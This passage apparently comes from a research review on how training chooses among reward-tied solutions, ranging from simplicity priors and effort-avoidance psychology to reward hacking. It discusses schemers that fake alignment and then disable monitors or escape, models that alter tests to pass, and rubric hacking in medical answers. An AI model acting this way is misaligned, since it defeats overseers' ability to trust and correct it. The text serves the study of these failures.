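where $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on the function. With $a = 1$, a function that is 10 bits simpler has a ceiling 1,024 times as high. This is only a ceiling, and a simple function can still be rare, although functions drawn at random usually lie fairly close to it on a logarithmic scale. The theory does not prove that a given map is biased, but describes the form that any bias will take.

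To extend results about random parameters to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, picks more or less evenly among all the parameter settings that fit the training data perfectly. The chance of learning a function is then its share of those settings. They call the assumption informal. According to *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), the bias at initialisation should similarly carry over to trained networks as long as training approximates Bayesian inference well enough.

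The bias towards simple functions also depends on how the network is initialised. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), it disappears in the fully chaotic limit, where a slight change of input leads to an unrelated output and random parameters are equally likely to produce any function.

### Does the argument apply to trained agents?

To predict an agent's shortcut from this mechanism, one needs four premises:

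1. Each tied solution has a definite description length.
2. Networks with random parameters express short solutions more often than long ones.
3. Training chooses among tied solutions in proportion to how often random networks express them.
4. The agent starts training in a state close enough to random for this to matter.

Length depends on the choice of language. A standard theorem limits how much that choice matters, because the lengths that two general-purpose languages assign can differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them. But a translator can easily take thousands of bits, and the tile and the exit differed by only 10. A language with a short word for exits and none for green might give the exit 30 bits and the tile 45, changing the odds from 1,024 to 1 for the tile to 32,768 to 1 against it.

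There is good evidence that random networks favour short solutions, at least for small networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found a strong correlation between simplicity and probability in a larger network that labelled 1,000 photographs. They tried several measures of complexity on the small network, which broadly agreed but differed in which regularities they captured. These differences could matter a great deal when two shortcuts are close in length.

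The idea that training picks evenly among the solutions that fit is harder to defend for reinforcement learning. Ordinary policy gradient widens any early lead one solution has over the others, so an agent may settle on a solution that only a small share of parameter settings produce.

Pretraining is the most serious difficulty in applying simplicity arguments to language models, because simplicity depends on the concepts the network already has rather than the designer's. A concept that took a vast amount of text to learn may then require almost no further learning to use. "Make the tests pass" can look simpler to a designer than "do what the user wants" because a short script can check it, but a model that has read millions of people's requests may represent both equally directly.

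Length can be defined in the network's own language by giving a solution with starting probability $p$ a length of $-\log_2 p$ bits, but a simplicity prior then adds nothing to what the starting policy already predicts. For example, a solution that the model tries 5 per cent of the time has a length of 4.3 bits, and one that it tries 1 per cent of the time has a length of 6.6 bits. The prior favours the first solution by 5:1, which is the ratio of their starting probabilities.

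People also often decide what is simple after seeing the result. They may call colour simple because a network preferred it to shape, for example, but the maze agents' apparent preference for colour depended on which colour channel they used. A fair test would choose the description language and calculate the description lengths before training. For small agents, one way to do this is to count how often random networks express each solution, as Valle Pérez and colleagues did.

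### Several motives for the same behaviour

Two agents can act identically throughout training but have different aims. A coding agent might write correct programs because it is trying to help the user or because it is trying to get a high score. As with the green tile, the difference shows only when the two aims lead to different actions.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model to predict which motives training produces. It describes an AI model in terms of cognitive patterns, which are parts of the AI model's computation that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence when the actions it causes lead training to reinforce it. To predict an AI model's motives, one identifies the patterns that would cause the training behavior that most increases their own influence on the finished model, then estimates how likely each of those patterns was to arise.

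Very different patterns pass this test. A fitness-seeker wants reward itself, or something closely connected to it, such as influence over how the model behaves after training. A schemer has an unrelated long-term goal and earns reward because a model that scores well is more likely to reach a position where it can pursue that goal. A kludge is a collection of narrower drives that happened to earn reward, such as making tests pass and agreeing with the user.

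If the reward favours altering the tests, an ideal version of each would alter them, so seeing a model hack its reward does not show whether it was thinking about reward. They would behave differently after training. A schemer that saw a safe opportunity might disable the systems that monitor it, while a kludge would be unlikely to devise a plan so unlike anything in training.

Selection by consequences can't distinguish between motives that have the same consequences, so the model also relies on implicit priors. These are whatever makes some patterns more likely than others before selection, including the content of pretraining and any preference for simple or fast computation. Because these priors determine the outcome of a tie, the problems of measuring simplicity apply here too.

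In a later clarification, one of the two researchers conceded that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main cause of AI motives. A system that thinks about its aims may revise them for reasons unrelated to its training reward. Much human motivation comes from culture rather than directly from the selection of ancestral behaviour, and AI systems that communicate and remember might go through something similar after deployment.

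### Evidence for selection and priors

Part of this account is measurable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tries to predict how a language model's behaviour will change during reinforcement learning from the state of the model just before it. Under GRPO, a behaviour that appears in a fraction $q$ of responses, with a mean advantage of $\bar{A}$, gains

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot q \cdot \bar{A}$$

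in log-weight per batch, where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. By this formula, a behaviour in 5 per cent of responses with an advantage of 1 gains as fast as one in 50 per cent with an advantage of 0.1.

The report fitted the constant to a single run and compared its predictions with the results of 318 runs. Prevalence before reinforcement learning helped predict the results, but prevalence and advantage together predicted them better. This supports combining a prior with selection for behaviours that a grader can see, but not for motives.

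In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the research group Geodesic applies similar mathematics to motives. It imagines a model with three cognitive patterns. One usually fails the task. The other two, one aligned and one misaligned, usually succeed in training, but the misaligned one behaves differently in new situations. Runs that began with different mixtures of the aligned and misaligned patterns had indistinguishable success rates throughout training, but only the run in which the aligned pattern began with the larger share behaved well afterwards. Because the two patterns have the same expected reward, their starting probabilities have the same winner-take-all effect as those of actions.

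*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) comes closer to testing this in a language model. It trains a model that can answer as either of two characters, Alice or Bob. Reinforcement learning on one set of questions raised the probability of answering as Bob to nearly 1. Accuracy rose on that set and fell to zero on another, even though the underlying questions were identical. The model had not forgotten the answers, but training had selected Bob along with his other habits. However, the reward probably favoured Bob on the training questions, so the experiment shows how training can select unrewarded behaviour along with rewarded behaviour, but not how it chooses between motives that earn the same reward.

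### What scheming costs

Simplicity and speed seem to favour different motives. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether a model might pretend to be aligned during training to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal can give a model a reason to do this, so a schemer's goal could be very simple. But a schemer also has to work out that it should do well in training and keep checking whether to stop pretending yet, which takes extra computation.

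Some people expect a schemer to need very little extra reasoning, since a capable model might easily see that good behaviour serves its goal and then wait for an obvious opportunity to escape. Carlsmith finds it more plausible that the first step takes little reasoning than that the second does. If developers set traps and monitor a model closely, it could need a lot of reasoning to tell a real opportunity from a fake one. A schemer that also sabotages its work during training needs even more reasoning to conceal the sabotage and keep its cover stories consistent.

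Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation scheming uses and how many parameters it saves. If a model performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and deciding to play along takes ten of them, the decision uses about 0.1 per cent of the computation available for earning reward. He assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model, so replacing a complicated goal with a simpler one would save no more than 0.0001 per cent of them. Because the share of computation lost is a thousand times the share of parameters saved, Carlsmith guesses that the extra computation scheming requires outweighs its simplicity.

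The comparison depends on how strongly training favours saving computation relative to saving parameters, since a 1 per cent saving in each may not matter equally. The calculation could also change if a model stores its decision to play along instead of deriving it for every input. Extra reasoning might require extra parameters too, which would make the schemer less simple as well as slower. Carlsmith calls the estimate initial and hazy, and thinks both effects could easily be lost in the noise of training.

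If the schemer's extra thinking leaves it less capacity for the task and so lowers its reward, it was never tied with the honest model. Speed breaks a tie only if both models earn the same reward and training still favours faster computation. The evidence on parameter settings does not establish that training does this.

Carlsmith speculates that schemers may have another disadvantage. Someone who loves laying bricks may do it better than someone who does it only for the money. Similarly, a model with many tastes and habits tuned to its tasks might outperform one that works out each time why the task serves a distant goal. If so, such a kludge would earn more reward than a schemer, even before accounting for any prior.

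### When thinking about reward wins

*Physics of RL*, an essay with a mathematical toy model, examines when training will produce a model that habitually reasons about how to get reward. Training doesn't have to produce such a model, because a model can learn rewarded actions without representing reward. At the extreme, it could memorise a good action for every training situation.

The toy model sorts attempts at a task into those that involve reward-seeking reasoning and those that do not. Let $p$ be the probability of such reasoning, $x$ the average reward with it and $y$ the average reward without it. The expected reward is

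$$J = p\,x + (1-p)\,y$$

The essay calls $y$ the local skill, because it comes from habits that work in one environment and may not transfer to others. Each of the three quantities is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, of an adjustable number. Calling these numbers $u$, $v$ and $w$, gradient ascent on $J$ leads to equations of the form

$$\frac{du}{dt} = p(1-p)(x-y), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = a\,p\,x(1-x), \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = b\,(1-p)\,y(1-y)$$

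Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, and the constants $a$ and $b$ set how fast. Reward-seeking reasoning becomes more common only while it earns more reward than the alternative. Both skills can eventually reach 1, so the two ways of thinking have the same maximum reward even when their expected rewards differ during training.

Suppose the model reasons about reward in 1 per cent of attempts, with $x = 0.6$, $y = 0.3$ and $a = b = 1$. The local skill at first improves about 70 times as fast as the reasoning spreads, because 99 per cent of attempts use it. By the time $y$ reaches $x$, the model still reasons about reward in barely more than 1 per cent of attempts, so the early advantage in reward has done almost nothing to spread the reasoning.

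According to the essay, reward-seeking can win in a single environment either by starting with a large advantage while the local skill improves slowly, or by starting with no advantage but improving fast enough to soon pull ahead.

Training on many environments changes the balance if the habit of thinking about reward transfers between them and local skills don't. With $N$ similar environments and complete transfer of the habit, the first equation gains a factor of $N$. While $p$ is small, $1/p$ then falls at a rate of about $N(x-y)$. In the example, the advantage $x-y$ adds up to about 0.82 over the time before the local skill catches up, so reward-seeking takes over if roughly

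$$N > \frac{1}{0.82\,p_0}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting probability. This takes about 120 environments if the model starts at 1 per cent, and about 1,200 if it starts at 0.1 per cent. The essay's own simulations show the same kind of trade-off, with an approximately straight line between the two outcomes when both axes are logarithmic. The pattern held qualitatively when environments differed from one another, provided that reward-seeking helped on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills.

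The model's prediction that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely is interesting, partly because variety is the usual remedy for shortcuts that depend on a single cue. But nobody has yet tested the equations on a language model. They also assume that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't improve attempts that involve such thinking. According to the essay, this assumption is probably unrealistic, and relaxing it in the most natural way would favour reward-seeking.

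Readers of *Physics of RL* raised other problems. One wanted the model to include a drawback to reward-seeking, which may not be worth learning if it only works in combination with the local skill. Another pointed out that arithmetic also transfers widely, without any thought of reward. Variety in training might therefore favour general problem-solving as much as reward-seeking, and the model cannot distinguish between the two. A third asked whether context-specific drives might make the best strategies easier to find than general reasoning about reward does.

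According to the essay, reward-seeking doesn't necessarily lead to bad behaviour. A model that aims to do what a good grader would reward could behave well in a new situation, but one that aims to satisfy its actual grader might alter the tests.

### Good answers with bad reasoning

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes an experiment that changed only the context of the reasoning and kept the same kind of final answer. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, coding problems with tests. One test in each problem was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially. The instructions encouraged the model to do this, and it did so in 28 per cent of its responses.

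The researchers then threw those responses away. They sampled ten responses to each problem to find honest ones, used another language model to filter out any remaining hacks, and checked the results by hand. This left 146 examples in which the program did what the problem asked. They trained the model to imitate these examples, but removed the instruction that had encouraged hacking.

On new problems of the same type, the trained model hacked significantly more often than before. A second model, trained on honest responses with the original instructions left in place, hacked less. The researchers call the first procedure, which removes the instructions, re-contextualisation. Reasoning about the tests is unsurprising when a model is told to pass them by any means. To reproduce the examples without that instruction, the model has to become more inclined to reason about the tests.

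Half of the responses mentioned the tests, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent identified an incorrect test. In one response, the model noticed that the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 was 0, but the test expected 20. It considered adding a special case for that test, then wrote the correct program. Training on this response rewards an honest answer but also makes the model more likely to consider cheating next time.

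When the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same data, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. A plausible explanation is that those two models already thought about hacking, so they mainly learned from the examples to end with an honest answer. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it.

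This was supervised imitation, not reinforcement learning, although imitating only approved responses resembles a policy-gradient update that gives them a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The change of instructions is more artificial, because reinforcement learning usually trains a model on the same prompt that produced its response. The researchers do not think their mechanism explains why current models hack. They found the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it.

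Alex Turner, who mentored the project, thinks the result supports a view he has held since 2022, that reward strengthens the computations that led to it instead of giving the model a goal to maximise. One reader replied that this conflates two claims. The experiment shows that the reasoning a model writes down affects how it later behaves, but not that training strengthens the hidden computation behind the text, because an update can make the same words more likely by changing the network in some other way.

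Several readers suggested training on the programs alone, with the reasoning removed. If hacking still rose, the honest programs would have to carry some trace of the original instructions. Most commenters expected the effect to shrink or vanish, which would mean the written reasoning was responsible.

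## Effort and information as costs

A solution with a short description can still take a lot of effort to carry out. Several psychological theories predict that people and animals, which tire and have limited attention, will choose the easier of two options that earn the same reward. Whether these theories also apply to an artificial agent depends on whether its training discourages effort.

### The law of less work

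The psychologist Clark Hull proposed a law of less work in 1943. According to Hull, if two sequences of behaviour take different amounts of work but have led to food equally reliably and equally often, an animal will gradually learn to choose the less laborious one. The law requires equal frequency because an animal also tends to favour a sequence that has earned more rewards, regardless of effort.

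Almost all the evidence for the law concerned physical work, although psychologists and economists often assumed it held for thinking too. *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010) tested this assumption in six experiments.

In the first experiment, 43 people chose between two decks of cards on a screen, 500 times each. The chosen card showed a number, and the participant had to say whether it was less than five if it was blue, or whether it was even if it was purple. In one deck, the colour matched that of the previous card 90 per cent of the time. In the other, it matched only 10 per cent of the time, so participants who used that deck had to switch tasks constantly, which is known to be demanding. The experimenters did not tell participants about this difference.

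On average, participants chose the less demanding deck 68 per cent of the time, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the other. Kool and colleagues checked several explanations besides effort. Participants believed that the session would last an hour whatever they chose, so they were probably not trying to finish sooner. The 14 people who made proportionally more errors on the less demanding deck still chose it 80 per cent of the time, which suggests that they were not trying to avoid mistakes. The 12 who had noticed no difference between the decks chose the less demanding one 71 per cent of the time, so they were not simply doing what they thought the experimenters wanted.

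Speed is harder to separate from effort. Weighting the reported response times by how often each deck required a switch gives an average of about 1.0 seconds per card for the easier deck and 1.3 for the harder one. Someone who wanted to finish cards quickly would therefore have preferred the easier deck even if switching took no effort. From all six experiments, Kool and colleagues conclude that none of time, errors or the rate of achieving goals wholly accounts for the preference.

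Later studies found the same preference, but its strength varied. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people chose the easier option 65 per cent of the time, and those with higher IQ scores avoided effort slightly more. With a different pair of tasks, the 50 participants in *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice* chose the easier one 87 per cent of the time. But people were relatively indifferent when the two levels of demand were distinguishable but close, as in the first experiments of *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*.

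The law describes a tendency. People in the two card studies still chose the harder deck for about a third of the cards, although a strict minimiser of effort would eventually have stopped using it.

### Weighing effort against reward

Later theories treat effort as one term in a calculation. The expected value of control, which Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen proposed in 2013, concerns cognitive control, the deliberate direction of attention that switching tasks requires. If success brings a reward $R$, and exerting an amount of control $u$ leads to success with probability $p(u)$ at a cost $c(u)$, people should choose the amount that maximises

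$$p(u)\,R - c(u)$$

Suppose a careful method succeeds 95 per cent of the time and costs 0.3, while a quick one succeeds 80 per cent of the time and costs 0.1. If success earns a reward of 1, the careful method is worth 0.65 on average after subtracting its cost, and the quick one 0.70. If the reward doubles, they are worth 1.60 and 1.50, so the careful method is better. This fits the evidence Kool and Botvinick (2014) describe that people find cognitive control costly and exert it robustly only when they have an incentive.

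Raising the reward does not change the choice between methods that earn the same reward. If both methods always succeed, the quick one is ahead by 0.2 whether the reward is 1 or 100. Under this theory, a bigger reward can lead someone to make an effort that improves the measured result, but not one that leaves it unchanged, so a larger reward for passing tests would give a coding agent no new reason to solve the problem instead of altering the check.

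Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, extend this reasoning to human cognition in general, which they study as the optimal use of limited computational resources. They look for the mental strategy that maximises expected utility minus the cost of computation. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, describe this as including the cost of cognitive resources in the agent's utility function. When two options earn the same reward, the one with the lower cognitive cost then has the higher utility.

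The accuracy of the prediction depends on the cost function, and a researcher can probably find some cost that makes any strategy people use optimal. This is the same problem as deciding what is simple after seeing the result. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that researchers sometimes turn a method for generating hypotheses into the claim that people really are resource-rational, and argues for keeping the two entirely separate.

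### Animals that work for free food

Some animals choose the harder option even when the reward is identical. In the 1960s, Jensen described rats that worked for food while the same food was freely available nearby, a behavior called contrafreeloading. According to *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage*, later studies found it in many other species, including pigs, giraffes, grizzly bears, chimpanzees, crows and Siamese fighting fish. *Contrafreeloading and its influencing factors in budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus)* presents it as contradicting Hull's theory and optimal foraging theory, which predicts that animals seek the most energy for the least effort.

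Domestic cats and pet dogs are exceptions. Delgado, Han and Bain (2021) report in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food* that cats prefer free food. Pet dogs will work for food but do not prefer to, according to *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference*.

One explanation, known as information primacy, is that working for food also provides information. An animal that keeps checking difficult food sources learns where it could eat if the easy source ran out. *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* explains that, under this explanation, hungry animals should contrafreeload less because they need the food now. *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens* describes an experiment in which Mongolian gerbils behaved roughly as information primacy predicts. They preferred hard-to-reach food when it was hidden,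 but chose the easy food when they could see both.

If this explanation is right, the two options did not offer equal rewards, because the harder one provided knowledge as well as food. Animals could still be weighing costs against benefits, and the experimenter would have overlooked one of the benefits. Another theory holds that succeeding at a task is rewarding in itself because it increases an animal's sense of control over its surroundings. This theory is harder to refute, since almost any preference for work could count as evidence of such a hidden reward.

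An artificial agent has neither motive unless its designers supply one. Metoyer, for example, gave agents a need to grasp things, which led some of them to keep picking up and dropping a key. This would have seemed a pointless effort to an observer who knew only about the reward for reaching the goal.

### The effort paradox

People also sometimes seek out effort, which psychologists call the effort paradox. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* describes two experiments in which people repeatedly chose between an easy and a difficult task. They strongly preferred the easy one overall, but some participants sometimes chose the difficult one, especially when they stood to gain more. How much the difficult task slowed a person down helped predict these choices. Part of the paradox may therefore be a measurement problem, because a task that most people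 find hard may require very little extra effort from a particular person.

People can also value an outcome more because they worked for it, and *A computational account of why more valuable goals seem to require more* cites many such cases. According to *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self*, this happens when people work for their own reward but apparently not when they work for someone else's.

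In a theory that Kool and colleagues discuss, the psychologist Robert Eisenberger proposed that the cost of effort also depends partly on experience, because people who have earned rewards through hard work come to find effort less unpleasant. *The effort hypothesis at the heart of the virtuous circle* goes further and argues that people are not inherently lazy, but keep making an effort as long as the results justify it. This still implies that they should avoid effort that brings no benefit, so it is largely consistent with Hull's prediction for a true tie.

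### Information as a cost

Effort is difficult to measure, but one theory expresses it in bits. To choose different actions in different situations, an agent has to use information about the situation. An agent that always does the same thing needs none. Policy complexity is the amount of information that an agent uses in this way, and researchers define it as the mutual information between states and actions:

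$$I(S;A) = \sum_s P(s) \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log_2 \frac{\pi(a|s)}{P(a)}$$

Here $P(s)$ is how often the agent is in state $s$, and $P(a)$ is how often it takes action $a$ across all states. The theory of policy compression holds that people and animals trade reward against this quantity. One way to express the trade-off is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{return}] - \beta\,I(S;A)$$

where $\beta$ is the price of each bit.

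Suppose there are four equally likely states and four actions. A policy that matches a different action to each state takes every action a quarter of the time overall but takes it with certainty in the right state. Each choice therefore uses $\log_2(1/0.25) = 2$ bits. A policy that always takes the same action uses $\log_2(1/1) = 0$ bits. If every policy below earns a reward of 1 and each bit costs 0.1, they score as follows:

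| Policy | Policy complexity | Reward | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same action in every state | 0 bits | 1 | 1.0 |
| Two actions, each used in two states | 1 bit | 1 | 0.9 |
| A different action in each state | 2 bits | 1 | 0.8 |

The matching policy would have to earn 1.2 to draw level with the fixed one.

These costs depend on the training situations, as reward ties do. If one of the four states occurred 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent, the matching policy would use only about 0.24 bits on average, and an extra reward of 0.024 would offset the cost. Treating rare cases differently adds little to this cost because the agent seldom has to do it.

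Policy complexity also differs from what people would normally call complicated. An agent that ignores its situation and acts at random uses 0 bits, the same as one that always takes the same action. Or suppose a gridworld agent has to go seven squares east and seven south. If it always follows the same route, it uses exactly 1 bit per move whether it zigzags or makes all the eastward moves first, because half the moves go east and half go south. Yet the zigzag seems more complicated and would probably take longer to describe.

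A penalty on using information always breaks a tie between policies of different complexity, but a limit on information may not. In the table, an agent that can use at most 1 bit cannot follow the matching policy. An agent that can use 2 bits can follow any of the three, and if using the extra capacity carries no penalty, it has no reason to prefer one. Theories of bounded agents often use penalties and limits interchangeably because the two can lead to the same policy when using more information would earn more reward, but they can lead to different policies in a tie.

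### People repeat the action that works everywhere

Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, tested the theory on 200 people recruited online. Participants saw one of three images at a time and pressed one of three keys. They had to learn by trial and error which keys were correct, and their pay depended on how often they pressed a correct one.

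The second of their three tasks included a true reward tie. In one condition, each image had its own correct key. In the other, the images had these correct keys:

| Image | Keys that always earned the reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | A |
| 2 | A or B |
| 3 | A or C |

For images 2 and 3, participants pressed A significantly more often than the other correct key. Someone who learned each image separately should have had no preference between the two. Participants also earned more and used less complex policies in this condition than in the one with separate keys.

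The theory predicts this preference because the best policy under a price on information has the form

$$\pi(a|s) \propto P(a)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. (Lai and Gershman define their $\beta$ the other way up, so that it multiplies the reward.) This is the formula for training with a penalty on departures from a reference policy, except that the agent's own average behaviour replaces the reference. Tied actions no longer keep their starting ratio, because the average changes as the agent does.

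The change favours A, the key that is correct for all three images. Suppose a participant makes no mistakes and at first presses the two correct keys equally often for images 2 and 3. Averaged over the three images, they press A two-thirds of the time, and B and C one-sixth of the time each. According to the formula, they should then press A four times as often as B for image 2, or 80 per cent of the time. That makes A even more common, so repeating the calculation gives 93 per cent, then 98 per cent. At the optimum, the participant presses A every time and ignores the images.

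On average, people preferred A, as predicted, but much less strongly than predicted. The average preference was about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. Lai and Gershman also report that most participants deviated from the best possible trade-off between reward and complexity.

People may also have preferred key A partly because it was easier to learn. It worked for every image, so anyone who let success with one image influence their guesses about the others would have found A sooner and pressed it more often, even if using information had no cost. Lai and Gershman compared their model with two alternatives that lack this kind of transfer, so their comparison does not rule out this explanation. A neural network would be prone to the same effect because it uses the same parameters for many states.

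The other two tasks provide some independent support. In one, the first image appeared three times as often as each of the others, and when people made mistakes on the rarer images, they slightly favoured the key that was correct for the common one. In the other, people had either one or two seconds to respond. With only one second, their policies were less complex, they earned less, and they more often pressed a key that was best for the other two images but not for the one in front of them. This fits the idea that using information takes time.

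Lai and Gershman also acknowledge an exception that resembles the effort paradox. In some situations, such as games with no explicit reward, people seem to prefer more complex policies, perhaps because these give them more control over what happens.

### A learner that pays for information

Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, built this cost into a reinforcement learning algorithm, MI-SARSA, which they published in September 2026. It extends SARSA, a standard method that estimates the return from each action in each state and updates the estimate using the reward and the estimated value of the next action. MI-SARSA also keeps a running average $p(a)$ of how often it takes each action, and replaces the reward $r$ with

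$$\hat{r} = r - \beta\,\big(\log \pi(a|s) - \log p(a)\big)$$

Suppose the agent goes up 30 per cent of the time overall but 90 per cent of the time in one square. With natural logarithms and $\beta = 1$, going up in that square lowers its reward by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. An action that is equally likely in every square incurs no penalty.

Wu and Sims tested the algorithm in two gridworlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses an 8 × 8 board with holes. It gets 10 for reaching the goal, loses 10 for falling into a hole and loses 1 for each step. In Cliff Walking, it crosses a 4 × 12 board beside a cliff, losing 1 for each step and 100 for stepping off the edge. They varied $\beta$ from 0 to 5 and averaged the results over 50 random seeds.

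In both gridworlds, a larger penalty on information led to simpler policies, which earned less reward. The model also predicts reaction times, assuming that the agent takes longer to select actions that are unusual for it. With a large penalty, the predicted times fell to their minimum over much of the board but stayed higher where a mistake would lose a lot of reward, such as near the holes and along the cliff. Wu and Sims calculated these times from the learned policies and did not fit them to human data.

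They then trained agents on a sequence of 20 different maps, with 100 episodes on each. Agents with a low information penalty lost more performance whenever the map changed than agents with a high penalty, but eventually did better on each map. With the highest penalties, some agents did better at the start of a new map than at the end of the old one, probably because they were still learning the basics.

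The algorithm models learners with limited attention and memory. Wu and Sims did not test it on reward hacking or on policies that earn the same reward. In their experiments, the more complex policies earned more, and a penalty on information could make an agent give up reward for a simpler policy. The same penalty would probably also affect an agent's choice when the simpler policy earns just as much.

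A detail of the method could determine which tied solution it favoured. Wu and Sims's written objective subtracts the average complexity of a choice once, while the algorithm subtracts a penalty at every step. Suppose a 5-step solution uses 2 bits per step and a 20-step solution uses 0.5. The written objective penalises the longer solution a quarter as much as the shorter one, but the algorithm penalises both for 10 bits in total, before discounting.

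### When effort costs an artificial agent anything

MI-SARSA is designed to subtract a penalty for information from the agent's reward. Most agents have no such penalty, and the return they learn from does not depend on how much computation they used to choose an action. In a typical gridworld agent, the network performs the same number of calculations for every move, however difficult the decision.

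Effort can still affect training indirectly. A designer may penalize it, as Yang and colleagues did for unnecessary tool calls, and discounting reduces the return from a slow solution. A length limit can also lower expected reward. If an honest solution runs over the limit and fails in 30 per cent of attempts, it earns on average at most 70 per cent of the full reward. In all these cases the reward explains why the agent chooses the easier solution, so no separate law of less work is needed. An agent's architecture may instead make a solution impossible, for instance if the network cannot retain enough information about the situation to carry it out.

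Language models are often trained with a kind of information penalty, the KL penalty. It compares the model's response with what the reference policy would have written for the same prompt, while policy complexity compares an action with the agent's average over all situations. A model that already writes a different program for every problem can keep doing so without any KL penalty. Under policy compression, it would be penalized for that variety, and penalized much less for using a single edit to disable the tests on every problem.

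To test these theories directly on reward hacks, researchers would need a hack and an honest solution with the same expected reward and about the same starting probability. They would measure how many tokens or bits each one requires, train the agent, and see whether it learned the one that requires fewer. They could then raise the reward for the other until the agent switched, and compare the increase with the theories' prediction. Three papers from 2026 address related questions, but none reports this test.

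### Changing strategy without a price on tokens

*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) raises the first objection to the idea that agents ignore effort that the reward doesn't penalize. It argues that language models become resource-rational without any reward for saving computation.

In one experiment, models had to work out from a table of trials which two of several variables determined an outcome according to a known logical rule. A model could check every pair against the table, or go through the trials one by one and eliminate pairs. The number of possible pairs rises from 3 with 3 variables to 120 with 16.

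Elimination works better for some rules than others. Under an AND rule, the outcome is 1 only when both variables are 1. If the outcome is 1 in a trial where 8 of the 16 variables are 1, both variables must be among those 8, which leaves 28 possible pairs. Under an XOR rule, the outcome is 1 when exactly one of the two variables is 1, so the same trial leaves 64 pairs.

Hu and colleagues gave 3,000 puzzles to two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek R1 and a Qwen3 model, and to related models without that training. The models mostly checked pairs when a puzzle had few variables and moved towards elimination when it had more. On XOR and its opposite, XNOR, the DeepSeek models shifted less, and the Qwen models hardly ever used elimination. Hu and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that the models weigh a strategy's benefit against its cost.

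Pressure to be accurate could also have produced the change of strategy. A model that lists 120 pairs has many chances to make a mistake, so training that rewards only correct answers could favour elimination on large puzzles. The models had also learned from text written by people, who usually avoid checking 120 cases one by one when they can. To separate these explanations, one could make a model solve the same puzzles by each strategy and compare accuracy and length. If both strategies were equally accurate and the model still preferred the shorter one, that would be evidence that effort affects its choice even though the reward does not penalise effort.

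The measurements are also fairly rough. Another language model classified the strategies, and it agreed with human labels on 86 of 100 test examples. The best statistical model of strategy choice used the number of pairs and trials as predictors and left much of the variation unexplained. Its pseudo-$R^2$ was 0.16, where 0 means that the predictors add nothing.

### Equal reward, unequal cost

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) applies a cost argument to reward hacking in tasks that have no automatic check, such as medical advice. A language model judges each response against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the criteria that the response meets.

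When the reward is a sum of separate scores, correctly deciding whether a patient needs emergency care may earn no more than reminding them to drink water. The decision requires clinical reasoning that the model cannot reliably do, while the reminder requires almost no learning beyond pretraining. The paper summarises this as "Equal reward, unequal cost" and concludes that maximising expected reward does not favour the emergency-care decision over the reminder.

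The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on such a reward. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the type of criteria used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, written by physicians, that test whether the response gets the important decision right for the patient. When told that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Another language model, rather than clinicians, scored the responses, but the sharp drop also appeared in a larger model and with other judges.

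The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could.

They then grouped the same criteria, so that a response earned a group's reward only if it met every criterion in the group. Suppose a group contains three equally weighted criteria, which the model meets independently with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. If the criteria are rewarded separately and summed, a small increase in any of these probabilities raises the expected reward by the same amount. With grouping, the effect of the increase is proportional to the probability of meeting the other two criteria, which is 0.81 for the hard criterion and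 0.09 for each easy one. The model therefore gains nine times as much from improving on the hard criterion as from an equal improvement on an easy one.

Grouping raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 34.9, and a fuller version that also cancels a group's reward for specified failures raised it to 36.8. Shortening the responses by 42 per cent without grouping raised the score only from 26.0 to 27.1. These results are good evidence that the way the reward combines criteria causes much of the problem, although even the best version scored far below the untrained model.

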